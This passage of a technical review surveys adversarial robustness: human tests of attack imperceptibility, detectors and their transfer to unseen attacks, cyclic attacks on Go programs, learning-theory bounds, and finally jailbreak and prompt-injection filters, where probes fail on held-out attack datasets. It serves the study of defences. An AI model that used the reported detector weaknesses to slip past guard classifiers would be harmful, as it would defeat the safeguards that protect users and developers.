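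Other researchers also claimed that people would not notice their changes, often without checking. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed such work and found that many papers had no assessment of picture quality by people, and that the studies which did ask people were too weak to support statistical conclusions. In their own definition, an attack is imperceptible if

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks, x is a real picture, x′ is its altered version and E is the average. They set Δ at 0.2 points on the rating scale.

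Researchers tested six attacks on ImageNet pictures with 346 participants, who first had to pass a colour blindness test because many such attacks work by changing colours. Three of the attacks recoloured pictures and three used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. All six failed the test of imperceptibility. OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently flagged pictures from four of the attacks, so it could serve as a cheap first check.

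This result makes the attacks less useful to someone who has to avoid suspicion. It matters much less to someone who streams a pirated boxing match, unlocks a stolen phone or enters a clumsily edited picture of a bird in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

### Training that is meant to carry over

Other researchers still limited the attacker but tested defences on types of change that were not used in training. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried 32 attacks of five types on networks trained with 100 ImageNet categories. Training against one type sometimes helped against another and sometimes hurt. The effect also depended on the size of the changes, so testing at a single size could mislead.

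The same group then developed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unforeseen attacks. Its first version compared each network with networks trained on the very attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies)

Both sums run over six sizes of the attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack. Existing defences offered little protection by this measure. A later version of the benchmark contains eighteen new attacks, including simulated snow and elastic distortion. Its developers found several training techniques that improved results on attacks left out of training.

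Hamm and Mehra had suggested training against several types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can involve a trade-off. For example, one pixel in a set of pictures might almost always reveal the class, while thousands of others are each very weakly correlated with it. An attacker who may change every pixel a little can reverse all the weak correlations but cannot flip the revealing pixel, so the classifier must rely on that pixel to resist this attacker. A second attacker, who may change one pixel a lot, can flip it. The classifier should rely on the thousands of other pixels to resist the second attacker, but the first attacker can reverse their correlations.

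Their experiments agreed with the theory. No network trained against several attacks matched the networks trained against only one. On MNIST, training against three norms together produced only 50% accuracy. This was partly due to gradient masking, in which training obscures the gradients that the training attack relies on without making the network harder to fool by other means.

The best evidence that protection can carry over to unseen attacks comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021). The paper replaces the pixel norm with a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations, which matches people's judgements of similarity better. Two pictures are close if they produce similar activations, even when a recolouring or slight distortion has changed most pixels. The pictures within a given distance of an original therefore cover many types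 of small change.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against the worst pictures they could find in this set and tested them on five attacks left out of training. They counted a picture as correct only if the classifier withstood all five attacks. On this measure, accuracy was more than twice that of the next best network, so the training carried over to several unseen attacks. But the next best network's accuracy must have been below 50%, so the comparison was with weak competitors.

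The defence also depends on how well the distance reflects human perception. Fazlija and colleagues consider perceptual distances more promising than pixel norms, but cite evidence that the standard ones do not always match human judgement. No limit on distance covers a digit generated from scratch that resembles no particular training picture.

### How to choose the attack that is left out

A detector's reported success on "unseen" attacks depends heavily on which attacks the researchers left out of training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a clear example in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. They added small trainable parts to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to separate clean photographs of faces from altered ones. They expected CLIP's training on natural pictures to help the detector recognise attacks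 of any kind.

In the main test, they trained the detector on one attack at a time and tried it on eight. The table gives its accuracy on four of those eight. TIFGSM, a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), smooths the gradient so that the attack also works on other networks. TIPIM alters photographs of faces so that recognition systems cannot identify the person.

| Detector trained on | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
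|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TIFGSM | 98.45% | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

A detector trained on FGSM was almost perfect on PGD, but PGD is FGSM applied repeatedly. Seven of the eight attacks in the study are FGSM or variants of it. The FGSM-trained detector did worst on TIPIM, the attack least similar to FGSM.

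The drop is larger than the accuracy suggests. Zhang and colleagues also report that macro-F1, an average that gives clean and altered pictures equal weight, fell from 99.81% to 84.39%. Together, the two measures imply that roughly 93% of the test pictures were altered, and that the detector missed about 6% of the TIPIM pictures, compared with less than 0.1% of the FGSM ones. An attacker who switched from FGSM to TIPIM would therefore evade the detector many times more often.

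Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difference between physical and digital attacks, which is doubtful because they made all eight attacks digitally. In a second set of tests with alterations of a different size, the same pair of attacks gave 99.67% accuracy. How different two attacks are therefore depends on the size of the alterations as well as the method.

Larger gaps appear between less closely related attacks. For example, the FGSM-trained detector of Metzen and colleagues did little better than guessing on one version of DeepFool. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar weakness in later detectors, which did reasonably well on mild attacks such as FGSM but less well on DeepFool.

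Their own detector follows a picture through the layers of the classifier. A small alteration hardly shows in the first layers, but its effect grows from layer to layer until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues convert the output of each layer into a vector like those language programs use for words, and treat the sequence of vectors as a sentence. A program designed to tell positive from negative sentences then decides whether the picture is clean. They report better results than six earlier types of detector on DeepFool and other strong attacks.

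In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. They argue that this is the usual situation because outsiders rarely see a detector's output, and they test an attacker with access to the detector separately, as a rare case. This assumption matters a great deal, because a new method of attack that ignores the detector is a much easier test than a familiar method aimed at it. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten earlier detectors by designing attacks to evade them.

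Zhang and colleagues did not test their detector on the most distant attacks either. All eight of their attacks make small, gradient-based changes to real photographs, so their results are little evidence of how well it would detect faces that a generator produces from scratch.

### Go programs and cyclic attacks

The game of Go removes several of these difficulties. The rules determine who has won, so nobody needs to judge whether the program has made a mistake. The attacker can only play legal moves. The defender can also be a program that plays far better than any human. Go should therefore be one of the easier settings for a system to learn to withstand unfamiliar attacks.

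Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its most effective method was the cyclic attack, in which the opponent lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Strong human players learned to use the attack without computer help.

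*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to contain cyclic attacks. The second alternated between training a new opponent and training KataGo against it, as Dunn and colleagues had done with images. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer.

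Some of these measures protected KataGo from known attacks, but none withstood the new opponents that Tseng and colleagues trained against the repaired program. These opponents could have exploited any weakness in the program's play, yet most of the reliable attacks they found were again cyclic, carried out in a different way. The defender had trained on many cyclic attacks and had learned to handle those examples without learning what they had in common.

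## 2018 to 2026: what learning theory proves about finite examples

KataGo still lost to new cyclic attacks after training on many earlier ones, whereas image classifiers can recognise new photographs after training on a tiny share of all possible images. In learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how complicated the rule it has to learn is, and on whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary.

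### Two measures of complexity

A learner chooses its rule from a class of rules, such as all linear classifiers. Theorists measure the complexity of a class one way when the examples are random and another way when an adversary picks them.

The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, measures how hard a class of rules is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of k inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. A learner then can't infer the labels of some of these inputs from the labels of the others. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), which reviews the classical results, v determines whether a class is learnable from random examples, and reaching an error rate of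 ε takes roughly v/ε of them.

When an adversary chooses the inputs, the measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of errors the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner, as in the bounds for worm signatures. The adversary's strategy forms a tree in which every fork is an input, with one branch for "yes" and one for "no". The adversary presents the input at the top, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the other branch and presents the next input. The labels along every path must fit at least one rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

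Neither definition includes the number of possible inputs. That number matters most when the class contains every possible rule. For 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, such a class shatters the whole input space, so both dimensions are about 10^1888. A defender who had seen a trillion labelled images would still know nothing about the label of any image not among them. The pessimistic argument about vast input spaces is correct in this extreme case, where the defender knows nothing about the rule in advance.

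### Thresholds on a line

A threshold rule labels every number up to some value a "yes" and every larger number "no". A single number can get either label, depending on a, but no choice of a labels 3 "no" and 5 "yes". The class of threshold rules therefore has VC dimension 1.

Suppose a learner sees n random examples and sets its threshold at the largest "yes" example. Its error rate exceeds 1% only if none of the examples fell in the 1% of the distribution just below the true threshold. The chance of that is at most 0.99^n, or about 5% for n = 300. This bound holds for every distribution, although there are infinitely many real numbers.

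An adversary can force errors on the same class indefinitely. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and presents 0.5. If the learner says "yes", the adversary answers "no", which puts the threshold below 0.5, and then presents 0.25. Each error halves the interval that contains the threshold, but there are always more real numbers inside it, so the class has infinite Littlestone dimension.

The halving has to stop on a computer, where an input can take only finitely many values. If the input is a brightness with 256 possible values, the adversary can force eight errors. There are 256^784, or 2^6272 (about 10^1888), possible grey pictures with 784 pixels. If the rule were a threshold in some fixed ordering of these pictures, the adversary could still force only 6,272 errors. For a threshold rule, the number of forced errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

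### A separator with a margin

For some classes the number of inputs doesn't matter at all. Suppose every input x is a vector of length 1 with a label y of +1 or −1, and some unknown unit vector u separates the two labels with a margin of 0.1:

y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ 0.1 for every input the adversary may present

The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, starts with weights w = 0 and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. After each error, it replaces w with w + yx. Two facts limit the number of errors M.

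1. Each error raises ⟨w, u⟩ by y⟨x, u⟩, which is at least 0.1. After M errors, ⟨w, u⟩ is at least 0.1M.
2. Each error raises ‖w‖² by 2y⟨w, x⟩ + 1. The first term is zero or negative because the prediction was wrong, so ‖w‖² grows by at most 1 each time. After M errors, ‖w‖ is at most √M.

Since u has length 1, ⟨w, u⟩ cannot exceed ‖w‖. Therefore 0.1M ≤ √M, so M is at most 100. The proof doesn't use the number of dimensions, so the bound is the same for a 784-pixel image of a digit and a photograph stored as 150,528 numbers.

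With a margin, the adversary cannot use the halving strategy, because it may not present inputs close to the true boundary. The bird-or-bicycle contest had a similar rule, which excluded pictures that people found ambiguous. However, the perceptron also needs the true rule to be linear, and no linear formula on pixels is known to separate birds from bicycles.

A limit on the number of errors also doesn't determine when they will happen. An attacker who has found one of the remaining errors can save it for an important occasion. This kind of guarantee therefore suits systems that can tolerate a single error, such as spam filters, better than it suits locks.

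### When the defender knows the permitted changes

Most theory about adversarial inputs deals with an attacker who starts from a real input x and may replace it with anything in a set U(x), such as all pictures within a distance η of x. The correct label remains that of x. A classifier's robust error rate is the share of real inputs x for which it mislabels at least one input in U(x).

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the VC dimension to this setting. They treat a classifier as always wrong on any input that the attacker can move across its boundary, and then compute the VC dimension of the modified classifiers. If this adversarial VC dimension is v, the number of training examples required is at most

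C · [v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε²

where C is a constant, δ is the probability that training fails, and ε is how much worse the learned classifier may be than the best one in the class.

Linear classifiers on d numbers have VC dimension d + 1, and Cullina and colleagues proved that a norm-bounded attacker does not change this. For other classes, an attacker can make the dimension much larger or much smaller. Their bound limits only how much more error the learned classifier has than the best classifier in the class, and a stronger attacker can increase the error of even the best classifier.

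Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that robust learning needs much more training data than ordinary learning in a simple model. Pictures of one class scatter around an average θ, and pictures of the other around −θ. Each of the d entries of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each entry of a picture has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

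A defender can build a linear classifier by averaging n examples, with the signs reversed in the second class, and using the result as the weights. A clean picture scores about d in favour of the correct class. An attacker who changes every entry by η can shift the score by η times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about ηdσ, which exceeds d in high dimensions. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. The attack fails once ηdσ/√n is less than d, which happens when n exceeds η²σ², or about η²√d when σ² is about √d.

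In this model, one example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean pictures. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of η²√d examples to become robust, up to a factor of log d. Their proof uses only one fixed alteration per class, so the extra examples are still needed even if the attacker never sees the classifier.

This result is compatible with the one for linear classifiers. Cullina and colleagues consider the worst possible distribution, for which even ordinary learning needs about d examples, while Schmidt and colleagues chose an easy one, for which ordinary learning needs far fewer. In the model Schmidt and colleagues use, doubling the number of dimensions, d, squares the number of possible pictures but multiplies the required examples by only about 1.4.

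Some kinds of data don't require the extra examples. In a second model, every pixel is either fully black or fully white, so the defender can undo small changes by rounding each pixel to the nearer value, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and at η = 0.1, rounding alone made a network nearly as robust on them as the best defense then known.

There is no such shortcut for CIFAR-10 photographs. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified its training photographs correctly even under attack, but it got only 47% of attacked test photographs right. They suspected that 50,000 training photographs were too few. A later network trained on 300 million artificial pictures got about 74% right, which fits this explanation.

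### When voting helps

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that a learner can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension, for any known set of permitted changes. The number of examples needed does not depend on how many changes are permitted. An earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour grew as k log k with k permitted changes, which makes it useless for the 10^1479 variants of a digit that Mądry and colleagues allowed.

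The guarantee requires an "improper" learner, which may combine several rules from the class into a rule outside it. An example from the proof shows why combining rules can help. Every rule correctly answers "yes" except at a few weak points near some real inputs, where it wrongly answers "no". No two rules share a weak point. A learner that must choose a single rule cannot tell from its sample which rules have weak points near the inputs it has not seen. For a suitable version of this class, any such learner has a robust error rate above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. But if three different rules vote, at most one of them is wrong at any point, so the majority is always right.

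Ordinary adversarial training looks for a single network with the lowest loss under attack, so this theorem does not cover it. The learner in the proof must also find rules that withstand every permitted change to its training examples, a difficult search that PGD only approximates. The number of examples it uses can be exponential in the VC dimension, although for linear classifiers it grows with about the square of that dimension.

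Montasser and colleagues also mention an all-powerful attacker who may replace any input with any other. If the correct label is still that of the original input, this attacker can make any classifier that uses both labels wrong every time. The only other classifiers are "always yes" and "always no", and one example can be enough to choose between them. Finite data are therefore sufficient, but the learned classifier is useless because it gives every input the same label. An unconstrained attacker poses a meaningful learning problem only if the inputs the attacker submits have correct labels of their own.

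### When the defender does not know the permitted changes

Defenders rarely know exactly what an attacker can do. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied a learner that isn't told which changes the attacker can make but can query a "perfect attack oracle". The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a permitted change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

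Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples one by one, correcting the classifier whenever the oracle finds a successful attack. It stops when the oracle can't find a successful attack on any training example. Each correction follows an error, so the number of corrections cannot exceed the learner's mistake bound. The perceptron in the earlier example would need at most 100 corrections if the attacked inputs also satisfy the margin.

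Montasser and colleagues proved that this approach can work for a class if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are not learnable when the permitted changes are unknown, although they are when the changes are known. More clean data would not help, because clean data do not show how far the attacker can move an input. With n possible thresholds, even a learner who knows the full distribution of clean inputs needs a number of oracle answers proportional to log₂ n.

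A perfect oracle is usually impossible to build because it would have to search every permitted change. Montasser and colleagues therefore also studied a defender who learns from a real attacker. The attacker knows the current classifier, and after each successful attack the defender sees the altered input and its correct label. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make.

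They also considered a defender who trains against one attack program and then stops. If the program does not learn or adapt over time, the defender can ensure that it rarely succeeds in future. A different program may still succeed often, as Hamm and Mehra's attack network did. Montasser and colleagues point out that no theorem guaranteed that adversarial training would generalise even to future attacks by the method used in training.

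### Attacks outside the training set

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a defender who has no access to the new attacker. They call an attacker unforeseen if it may make every change allowed in training, plus others. By this definition, a new attack method that stays within the distance limit used in training is not unforeseen, although it can still defeat a defence.

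Their bound treats a classifier as two parts. The first part turns an input x into a vector of features φ(x), and the second turns the features into an answer. The bound depends on how far an attacker can move the features:

variation over T = average over x of the largest ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

If moving the features by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr, then the average loss under T exceeds the loss under S by at most L times the variation over T. With L = 1 and an average movement of 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.1.

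The defender cannot measure the variation over T without knowing T. Dai and colleagues assume that features which vary little over S also vary little over T, and they train networks to keep the variation over S small. No set of old attacks can confirm this assumption, because it concerns how the new changes relate to the old ones. Combined with perceptual training, this method raised accuracy by 21% against attacks based on perceptual distance. For unbounded changes, Dai and colleagues expect the difference in loss to be large and possibly infinite.

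They also point out that the set of perceptually similar pictures Laidlaw and colleagues trained on already contains a large part of the attacks held out for testing. This weakens the best earlier evidence that protection carries over to new attacks.

### Arbitrary inputs, with permission to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removed all limits on the attacker's inputs. A learner trains a classifier h on n random labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about h then replaces any number of n test inputs with inputs of any kind. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch, decides which inputs to reject, and classifies the rest.

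Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It looks for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on many of the test inputs.
2. It rejects every input on which c and h disagree.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining test inputs, until no rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm could use the true rule as c and would continue. So when it stops, at most a fraction ε of its answers are wrong. It also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

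With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects are both at most

ε = √[(2v/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For δ = 5%, this gives the following limits for thresholds (v = 1) and linear classifiers on digits (v = 785).

| Training examples, and test inputs | Thresholds | Linear classifiers on digits |
|---|---|---|
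| 10,000 | 5.4% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 18% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.07% | 2.1% |

This contradicts the strong version of the argument against learning from finite data. The attacker can study the classifier and then submit any vector, but still causes few errors. The defender doesn't need any labeled examples of attacks.

The defender needs both abstention and the batch. Without abstention, the learner would have to guess about inputs unlike its training data. If inputs didn't arrive in a batch, an attacker could find one that the learner gets wrong and send it repeatedly. In a batch, the repeated input makes up a large share, so the algorithm detects any rule that disagrees with h about it.

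Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one misclassified picture and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. These copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but does not use the batch as a whole, rejected only 24% of the inputs. A simple version of the new method, which trained a second classifier to tell training pictures from test pictures, had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. This was a mild test because near copies are easy to notice in a batch.

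One drawback of the guarantee is that its formula puts no fixed limit on the share of attacked inputs that the learner rejects. If an attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the learner may reject up to 30% plus ε of it. Rejection would be harmless for a stolen phone but not for a car that has to decide whether to stop.

The number of examples grows with v/ε² instead of the usual v/ε. A matching lower bound shows that some classes need this many, both labelled and unlabelled. The true rule must also belong to the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share r of inputs, the learner cannot guarantee that both its errors and its rejections stay below √(r/8), which is 3.5% for r = 1%.

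The bound also limits only the error rate. With a million test inputs and thresholds, a rate of 0.65% allows up to about 6,500 wrong answers, and one is enough for a thief with a stolen phone. Formulas like this one give no useful bound for modern neural networks with realistic amounts of data, because these networks can represent far more complicated rules than linear classifiers can.

### Attacks mixed into a stream

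Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that receives T inputs in this way. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker may insert inputs of any kind, and the learner never finds out which ones. After each answer, it sees the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary input, but it can abstain on the attacker's inputs without penalty.

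If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, earlier work limits the total error over T inputs to about v² log T, where v is the VC dimension of the class. Edelman and Goel proved that without this knowledge, the total error can grow at least as fast as √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

The proof divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. One block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs. In the others, the attacker imitates ordinary inputs, so the learner cannot tell which block is the ordinary one. Abstaining loses a point only if the input is ordinary, so it loses 1/1,000 of a point on average. Answering "no" loses about as much, because about one input in 1,000 has the label "yes". Over a million inputs, the learner loses several hundred points whatever it does.

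An earlier algorithm comes close to this limit for classes with VC dimension 1, which include thresholds on the real line. Allowing the learner to abstain can therefore reduce the total error an attacker can force over T inputs from T to about √T, so the average error per input falls towards zero as T grows. For linear classifiers in two dimensions, Edelman and Goel give an algorithm with a total error of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. They do not extend this result to higher dimensions, which image classifiers require.

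In related work from 2026, Larsen and others study an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples to the training data. Some learning methods that are optimal for random data are no longer optimal under this attack, but choosing a rule that fits all the data remains reliable.

### Why detection is also hard

Tramèr showed in 2022 that detecting a suspicious picture and classifying it correctly are closely related tasks for norm-bounded attacks, even though detection may seem much easier.

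Suppose a classifier paired with a detector accepts a real picture x and labels it correctly, and for every picture within η of x either gives the right label or rejects it. A defender can use this pair to build a classifier that never rejects an input. For an input z, the new classifier searches all pictures within η/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives that picture's label. If z is within η/2 of x, the search succeeds because x is accepted. Any picture it finds is accepted and within η of x, so its label is correct. The new classifier therefore labels x correctly after any change of up to η/2.

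The search is far too slow to run, since even a small distance limit leaves more than 10^800 variants of a digit. But it needs no additional training data, so a finite set of examples that suffices for a robust detector at distance η also suffices for a robust classifier at distance η/2. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues for classifiers at distance η/2 therefore also applies to detectors at distance η.

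Tramèr's argument concerns a detector that is fixed before the attack, so it does not conflict with the guarantee for Rejectron, which selects what to reject only after receiving the attacker's whole batch.

Defenders have also tried to model normal inputs and flag everything else, as Song and colleagues recommended for network traffic. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and Fang and others proved in 2022 that it is impossible to learn in some settings. One obstacle is that normal and abnormal inputs can be identical, in which case no detector can separate them reliably, however many normal examples it has. An attack that imitates normal traffic comes close to this case.

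### Attacks as useful examples

Attacks can also make learning faster. Once a classifier is wrong on only one input in a million, a defender who draws random examples has to check about a million to find one error, whereas a successful attack supplies one immediately.

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) studied a "strong adversary" that may alter inputs in any way but must return errors that look like a random sample of all the classifier's errors on ordinary data. They proved that a learner facing this adversary can reach an error rate of ε after about v rounds multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), instead of needing about v/ε random examples. When ε is one in a million, log₂(1/ε) is about 20.

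With probability at least 2/3, the learner either reaches this error rate or presents a classifier against which the attacker is not strong. In the second case, the attacks must follow some pattern that ordinary errors do not, such as being concentrated in one region. Głuch and Urbanke hope defenders could use this pattern to detect attacks, but they do not prove that they can.

A real attacker has no reason to supply a representative sample of errors and can send the same one every time. For this reason, Głuch and Urbanke consider an unrestricted attacker impossible to defend against in their setting, where the learner always answers. Their guarantee also covers only the error rate on ordinary data, so a classifier that meets it may still be wrong on rare inputs that an attacker can find.

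### Assumptions and results

| Setting | Main assumptions | Do finite examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Finite VC dimension | Yes, about v/ε |
| Adversary picks every input | Finite Littlestone dimension, correct labels after each answer | Yes, after a limited number of errors |
| Adversary picks every input, thresholds on the real line | Correct labels after each answer | No |
| Known permitted changes, Montasser and colleagues in 2019 | Finite VC dimension, rules may vote | Yes, but sometimes exponentially many |
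| Unknown permitted changes, Montasser and colleagues in 2021 | Finite Littlestone dimension, a perfect attack oracle or a record of successful attacks | Yes |
| More changes than in training, Dai and colleagues | Features vary little under the new changes | Only if the assumption holds |
| Arbitrary inputs in a batch, Goldwasser and colleagues | Finite VC dimension, abstention, unlabelled test inputs | Yes, for a small share of errors |
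| Arbitrary inputs in a stream, Edelman and Goel | VC dimension 1, abstention, correct labels after each answer | Errors continue but become rarer, about √T in total |
| Detector fixed before a norm-bounded attack | Limit of η on changes | Only if they suffice for a robust classifier at η/2 |
| Attacker returns typical errors, Głuch and Urbanke | Finite VC dimension | Yes, with far fewer than random examples, for ordinary accuracy |

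## 2022 to 2026: language models and filters trained on known attack prompts

Someone attacking a language model can write an input from scratch, whereas most attackers in learning theory start from a real one. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of one defence, uses an unconstrained attacker who can submit any text.

### Distance and meaning in text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt needs to be about 380 tokens long to have as many possible values as a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. The size of the input space therefore does not explain the difficulties specific to text.

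An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word slightly, because token numbers are only labels and neighbouring numbers may stand for unrelated words. Counting the tokens that differ between two texts would give a defender a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Changing two words can turn "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question, into a question about murder. Translating a request into French changes nearly every token but preserves its meaning.

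There are also many ways to word the same request. If a request has 20 words and each could be any of three interchangeable words, there are 3^20 versions, or about 3.5 billion. Reordering sentences or adding an introduction produces more.

Researchers therefore define attacks on language models by their effect. For Yin and colleagues, the attacker looks for a prompt Q that maximises

Pr[the filter passes Q, and a judge finds the response to Q harmful]

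This is a probability because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The attack class consists of every prompt for which the probability is high enough to worry the defender, whatever the prompt looks like. A prompt can belong to the class for one model and not for another.

Membership also depends on the judge. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the measured attack success rate varies with both the set of harmful goals and the judge. Human judges don't fully agree with each other. For *AlcaTRAz* (2026), Reš, Kaška and colleagues had five people rate 1,104 responses to harmful and harmless prompts. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

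### Refusal training and guard classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page.

Developers teach refusal by collecting harmful requests and training the model to decline them. This is adversarial training with a refusal as the correct answer. Many developers add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, responses or both. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that large language models are slow to retrain, so their refusals often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

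Both methods learn from finite collections. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, describes one with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. A collection's size can be a poor guide to its variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one released attack set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it. The study replaced that set with one containing 850 different requests.

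In 2023, Wei and others gave two influential explanations for why refusal training fails. One was that the aims of being helpful and refusing harmful requests conflict. The other, which they called mismatched generalisation, was that a language model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, then learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower set of examples. It can therefore carry out requests in forms that the refusal examples never covered. The models they studied are long out of date, but this explanation can still be tested by checking whether a defence does well on prompts similar to its training examples and worse on others.

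This test takes little compute on simple classifiers, which researchers can retrain in minutes, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Repeating a language model's refusal training that often would take far more.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its classifiers were linear probes on a language model's internal activations. For a prompt with activation vector h, a probe computes the score w·h + b, and a higher score means a more suspicious prompt.

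The usual procedure, cross-validation, holds back a random fifth of the prompts for testing, so the probe has already been trained on other prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, the usual test, and 0.912 on held-out datasets, a stricter one. The probe therefore misranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. Part of the increase in errors may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales need not match. For the other three models he tested in full, AUC was at least 0.998 in cross-validation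 and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets.

Six datasets came with official test sets, which allows a comparison for each. The table gives the share of prompts the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly.

| Dataset | Contents | Rest of the dataset used in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
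| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary office email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The last two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The probe transferred very well to SafeGuard, but on Enron it flagged about 17% of ordinary emails as malicious.

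Results on other held-out datasets varied just as widely. The probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, which hide instructions in the output of software tools, and 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A developer could not have predicted these results from cross-validation, where every model scored almost perfectly.

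Some of the transfer depended on similar datasets that remained in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and their prompts produce similar activations. When Fomin held out both at once, average accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Related examples can also lower accuracy, as accuracy on a set of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when he removed two other datasets of hidden instructions from training.

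### What the probes had learned

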